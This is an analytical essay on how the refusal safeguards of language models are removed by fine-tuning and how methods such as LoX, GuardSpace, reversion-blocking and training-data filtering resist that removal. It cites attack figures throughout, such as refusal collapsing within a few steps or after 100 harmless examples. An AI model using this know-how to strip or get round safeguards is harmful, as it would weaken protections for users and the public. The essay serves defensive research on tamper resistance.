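Many safeguards are easy to remove, but the size of the change safety training made to the model is a poor guide to how much effort it takes to remove them. Someone who has only the safety-trained weights has to find a change that removes the safeguard, but they can train as many of those weights as they like to find it.

### Subtracting the safety update

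Suppose safety training turned a weight matrix W₀ into W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW has rank k. Then

W − ΔW = W₀,

so the change that undoes the training, −ΔW, also has rank k. Every small safety update has an equally small reversal.

Computing that reversal requires W₀, though, and anyone who has W₀ already has the model without the safeguard. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point in *LoX* about possible misuse of their method, which also starts from ΔW. The subtraction would help an attacker only if it removed refusal and kept everything else the model had learned since W₀, which is hard if safety shares directions with other abilities.

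A person who has only W must search for a change instead. Even a rank-one change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,191 free parameters, and the singular directions of W may not reveal the right values. But the search doesn't have to find −ΔW, because many different changes can produce the same behavior, and the change can be large.

The size of the smallest change that would remove a safeguard is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to remove it. In the mathematical experiments, training 13 numbers took 90,000 sampled answers, and every training step still required running the entire model. Repairing refusal took only one example, even though it involved training far more numbers.

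The number of examples, training steps and amount of computation an attack needs measure resistance more directly. By these measures, ordinary safety training is often weak. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite earlier experiments in which training on standard instruction data sharply reduced refusal in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo within five steps. In other cases, 100 harmless examples were enough. These figures apply only to the attacks that researchers tried, so a safeguard that survives one attack may still fail against a better one.

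### Why harmless training can weaken refusal

If refusal depends on only a few directions in the weights, it is surprising that training on harmless data can weaken it. In a model with n weights, a random update has on average d/n of its squared length along any d fixed orthogonal directions. With a billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, that fraction is one millionth. By this reasoning, training on math problems should barely affect refusal.

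Springer and colleagues argue that the reasoning fails because the weights don't move in a straight line during training. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how quickly the model's probabilities for safe answers change as the weights change. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the damage to safety is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The sensitive directions are those in which F is largest.

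Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−t·g + (t²/2)·Hg.

Even if the first term has no component along the sensitive directions, the second can have one, because the gradient changes direction as the weights change.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can damage safety even if it starts by changing only a weight that doesn't affect safety. Suppose that the damage to safety is ½λy² and the fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, and that both weights start at zero. At first, changing y doesn't affect the loss, so training moves only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss. After time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2, so the damage is about λc²t⁴/8. Training for twice as long therefore does about 16 times as much damage.

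This fourth-power growth is the main theoretical result of Springer and colleagues, who present it as an explanation for why refusal can seem to collapse suddenly. They derive it from three conditions: sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the gradient starts nearly orthogonal to them, and Hg has a component along them. They call the third condition curvature coupling.

The proof has a gap because its approximation of the damage leaves an error proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The damage can also be much smaller than predicted if the safe region curves in the same way as the training path. For example, if the damage in the two-weight model is instead ½λ(y − cx²/2)², all three conditions still hold, but training stays very close to the safe curve y = cx²/2 and does almost no damage.

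The experiments don't fill this gap, because they measure neither the curvature coupling nor how damage grows over time. Springer and colleagues think calculating the necessary second derivatives would take too much computation, although they also suggest that developers estimate the coupling before training.

They tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few directions dominated. But if each answer contributed one gradient, F could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so much of this concentration comes from the small sample.

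They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, datasets that did more harm usually produced more overlap. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. The overlap score uses only the finished update, so it can't show that the overlap began near zero and then grew. It also rises with the square of the update's size, so a dataset can score higher just by moving the weights further.

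The harmfulness scores themselves are informative. They run from 1 to 5 and are averages over answers to 520 harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 math problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
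| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

LoRA training on summaries or math left Llama's harmfulness score essentially unchanged, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Training on the same math problems made Qwen much more harmful. Fine-tuning therefore does not always erode safety, and its effect depends heavily on the model.

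Training fewer parameters did not protect against harmful data. LoRA did slightly more damage than full fine-tuning in both models, possibly because the LoRA runs made three passes through the data instead of one.

### A direction back toward earlier training

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, attribute the erosion to the order of training. They hypothesize that large early training phases shape a model deeply, while later alignment moves it only a short distance away. Further fine-tuning then tends to move the model part of the way back.

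To test this, they defined a "reversion direction" that points from the aligned model toward a reference point representing its earlier training. They then fine-tuned the aligned model further and measured the cosine similarity between the shift in its activations and this direction. The similarity was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Squaring these figures gives the share of the shift that lies along the direction, which rose from 18% to 42%.

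All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. Random directions are a weak control, because activations vary unevenly, which can make even unrelated shifts look similar.

Blocking movement along the direction gives stronger evidence. After 100 steps, it changed the similarity from 0.65 to −0.21 and reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. A perfect block would leave a similarity of zero, so the intervention seems to have pushed the model slightly the other way, which may explain part of the improvement. Poppi and Lukas do not claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety.

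These results fit poorly with the idea that updates start out orthogonal to whatever matters for safety, since the similarity was already substantial after one update. They don't refute that idea, because Poppi and Lukas measured activations, while Springer and colleagues' theory is about weights.

The experiments concern the accidental loss of safety. Blocking the reversion direction can help a developer who wants to keep a model safe while adapting it, but it does nothing to stop someone who controls the training and wants to remove the safeguard.

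### Making the safety update larger

The same low-rank structure that makes a reversal small can also help a developer strengthen a safeguard before releasing a model. Low-rank extrapolation, or LoX, moves the weights further in the direction that safety training already took them:

W′ = W₀ + ΔW + αUUᵀΔW,

where the columns of U are the k strongest output directions of ΔW. Perin and colleagues mostly used α = 1.25, which makes the k strongest components of the update 2.25 times as strong. For their main model they chose k = 6, because six components per matrix were enough to reproduce the aligned model's refusal rate to within one percentage point.

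They aligned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B themselves, using 22,500 or 65,600 pairs of better and worse answers, and then fine-tuned the models with and without LoX. Each entry below gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning, first without LoX and then with it. The last two rows are deliberate attacks.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, 65,600 pairs | Llama 2, 22,500 pairs | Mistral, 65,600 pairs |
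|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 11 → 0 | 47 → 13 | 22 → 10 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32 → 9 | 69 → 56 | 69 → 66 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52 → 7 | not given | not given |
| A new identity for the assistant | 84.3 → 42.3 | 69.3 → 81.3 | 36.6 → 3.3 |
| Harmful answers | 63 → 9 | not given | not given |

LoX helped in all but one of these cases, often by a lot. The exception was a deliberate attack on the Llama model with less alignment data, where the attack's success rate rose by 12 points.

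To see how this could work, suppose a model refuses as long as some internal quantity stays above 1. Alignment sets the quantity to 2 and fine-tuning lowers it by 1.5, so the aligned model ends at 0.5 and stops refusing. If LoX first raises the quantity to 4.5, the same fine-tuning leaves it at 3, so the model still refuses. Perin and colleagues found something similar when they mapped the success rate of harmful requests around each model. The ordinary aligned model sat in a narrow safe region, while LoX had moved it to a flatter region farther from the edge.

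On this account, LoX makes refusal harder to remove but doesn't prevent its removal. When Perin and colleagues trained for longer on Dolly and compared the most helpful model from each group, 33% of harmful requests succeeded with LoX and 60% without it. When they trained on math at a higher learning rate, LoX made no difference after one or six passes through the data, and made the model less safe after two.

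Those longer and faster runs used only harmless data. The deliberate attacks used fixed datasets, so the results don't show how well LoX would resist an attacker who adapts to it. LoX also can't protect a model family whose unaligned version is public, such as Llama 2, because an attacker can start from that version.

Making the update larger has side effects too. One Mistral model produced nonsense at α = 1.25, so Perin and colleagues lowered α to 0.5. Extrapolating all of ΔW broke the models sooner than extrapolating only its strongest directions. In the main comparison, helpfulness and math accuracy stayed about the same, but neither measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

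Preserving the original safety update, ΔW, may not be enough to keep a model safe. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) defines an alignment direction as the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, and finds that changes orthogonal to it quickly damage safety. Nearly all possible weight changes are close to orthogonal to any given direction. A model can therefore keep all of ΔW and still lose its safeguards through other changes, which is another reason not to equate the size of ΔW with the size of an attacker's target.

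### Shielding harmful requests from fine-tuning

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardSpace, a method that restricts the fine-tuning itself. Both of its parts start by running the aligned model on several hundred harmful prompts and recording the inputs X to each weight matrix W.

One part separates the components of W that matter for harmful prompts from those that don't. It computes C = XXᵀ, which is large along directions that harmful prompts activate strongly, and applies SVD to WC. The 128 components with the smallest singular values initialize a LoRA adapter, and the rest stay frozen.

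The other part is a projection P that removes from the adapter's input every direction that harmful prompts use. For an input x, an adapter with matrices B and A adds BAPx to the output. For example, suppose all harmful prompts give inputs along (1, 0). P then sets the first number of each input to zero. The adapter receives (0, 0) for a harmful prompt and changes nothing, but it receives (0, 1) for an input of (1, 1) and can still change the output.

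The projection can't be this exact in practice. Several hundred prompts contain thousands of tokens, which could easily span all 4,096 directions of a typical input and leave none unused. The method presumably treats directions that harmful prompts use very little as unused.

Zhang and colleagues tested GuardSpace on 1,000-example datasets in which 10% of the examples were harmful. After ordinary LoRA training on four such datasets, Llama 2 7B Chat gave unsafe answers to 43.1% of malicious prompts on average. With GuardSpace the figure was 2.7%, below the original model's 4.4%, and the model did slightly better on the tasks than it did with LoRA. When harmful examples made up 20% of the math dataset, the unsafe-answer rate was 60.0% with LoRA and 2.4% with GuardSpace.

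The next table shows the percentage of unsafe answers with each part alone, again with 10% harmful data.

| Method | Llama 2, math | Llama 2, news sorting | Mistral, math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0 | 17.6 | 60.0 |
| Freezing only | 52.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| Projection only | 5.2 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Both | 3.6 | 2.4 | 12.4 |

Freezing the safety-relevant components offers almost no protection by itself, and on the news task it made the model much less safe. The adapter can still add a change that cancels the effect of a frozen component, so a safeguard can fail even if training never changes the weights that seem to contain it. The projection prevents this for harmful prompts because it blocks the adapter's input. With a random projection, nearly all attacks still succeeded.

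The protection also extended to harmful prompts unlike those used to build it. Zhang and colleagues built a projection from hateful prompts about gender, nationality and religion, then tested it on prompts about disability. With the projection, the rate of unsafe answers was 0.59%, the same as the original model's, while LoRA's was 34.4%. On a different benchmark, the rate with the projection was 18.8%, slightly above the original model's 15.2%.

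These tests deliberately contaminate at most 20% of the data, and they assume that the defender runs the training. Anyone who holds the weights can train them without the projection. GuardSpace also protects only the model's responses to harmful requests. Emergent misalignment appears in answers to ordinary questions, where the adapter can still change the output, so there is little reason to expect the method to prevent it.

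### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusal can access it. Filtering the training data aims to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge. If filtering works, an attacker has no small late update to reverse and would have to teach the model the missing material.

The Chinese company Moonshot did this for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes it as an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments. The filtered model scored 81% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities,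 while an unfiltered version scored 90.5%.

The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability intact. The filtered model still outperformed the previous version, according to InternetUA. The ability probably survived because hacking draws heavily on general programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering should work better for knowledge that has few other uses.

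The two scores also don't measure tamper resistance. A tamper test would record how many examples and how much compute it takes to bring the filtered model back to 90.5%. If a modest amount of fine-tuning on public security material were enough, the filtering would mainly deter people who use the model as released.

Even so, filtering can matter when a model has few other safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026), British and American government testers found that the safeguards of an earlier model, Kimi K3, did not block offensive hacking tasks. An attacker who wanted help with those tasks would not have needed to remove any refusals.

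Filtering is harder to apply to refusal or sycophancy, because a model needs to be able to comply with requests and agree with people. These abilities are a problem only in the wrong circumstances.

### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any restriction on how others train them becomes voluntary. LoX and data filtering still apply, because they change the weights before release.

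Hosted fine-tuning is different because the customer uploads data, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The provider can decide which parameters change, so limiting their number actually constrains the customer. The provider could allow changes only to singular values, or it could use GuardSpace, which took 17 to 25 minutes per model to set up in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

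Letting customers fine-tune only the singular values would stop them from creating new links between singular directions. That might make it harder to install an unfamiliar behavior, but removing refusal may only require weakening existing links. Rescaling has destroyed other behaviors, including a small model's German and a larger model's ability to follow instructions.

SVF also gives the customer a lot of freedom to change the model, since it can train hundreds of thousands of multipliers. A much tighter limit, such as TinyLoRA's 26 bytes, would keep a customer from teaching the model a body of dangerous knowledge, though it might still let the model use dangerous knowledge it already has. Tight limits on hosted fine-tuning could therefore work well with data filtering, which removes some of that knowledge beforehand.

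It is not yet known whether restricting fine-tuning to singular values would work as a safeguard. The SVF experiments on language models trained task skills on ordinary data, so they don't show what a hostile customer could do with the same multipliers. GuardSpace is the closest tested method, but its protection comes from a projection built from harmful prompts, not from the adapter's small size.

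A direct test would give the same harmful data to customers limited to SVF, LoRA or GuardSpace, and compare how many examples each method needed to remove refusal. It would also measure how much each method improved a legitimate task, because a restriction that blocks harmful changes only by blocking nearly all learning would have little commercial value.

A provider also has to check each model after fine-tuning, however tightly it restricts the updates. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show that testing a model's answers before an update can't certify how it will behave afterwards. They recommend examining the weights, the update rule or the updated model's behavior. A provider that hosts fine-tuning can do all three before giving the customer access, but a developer that has published its weights usually won't know that someone has updated them.
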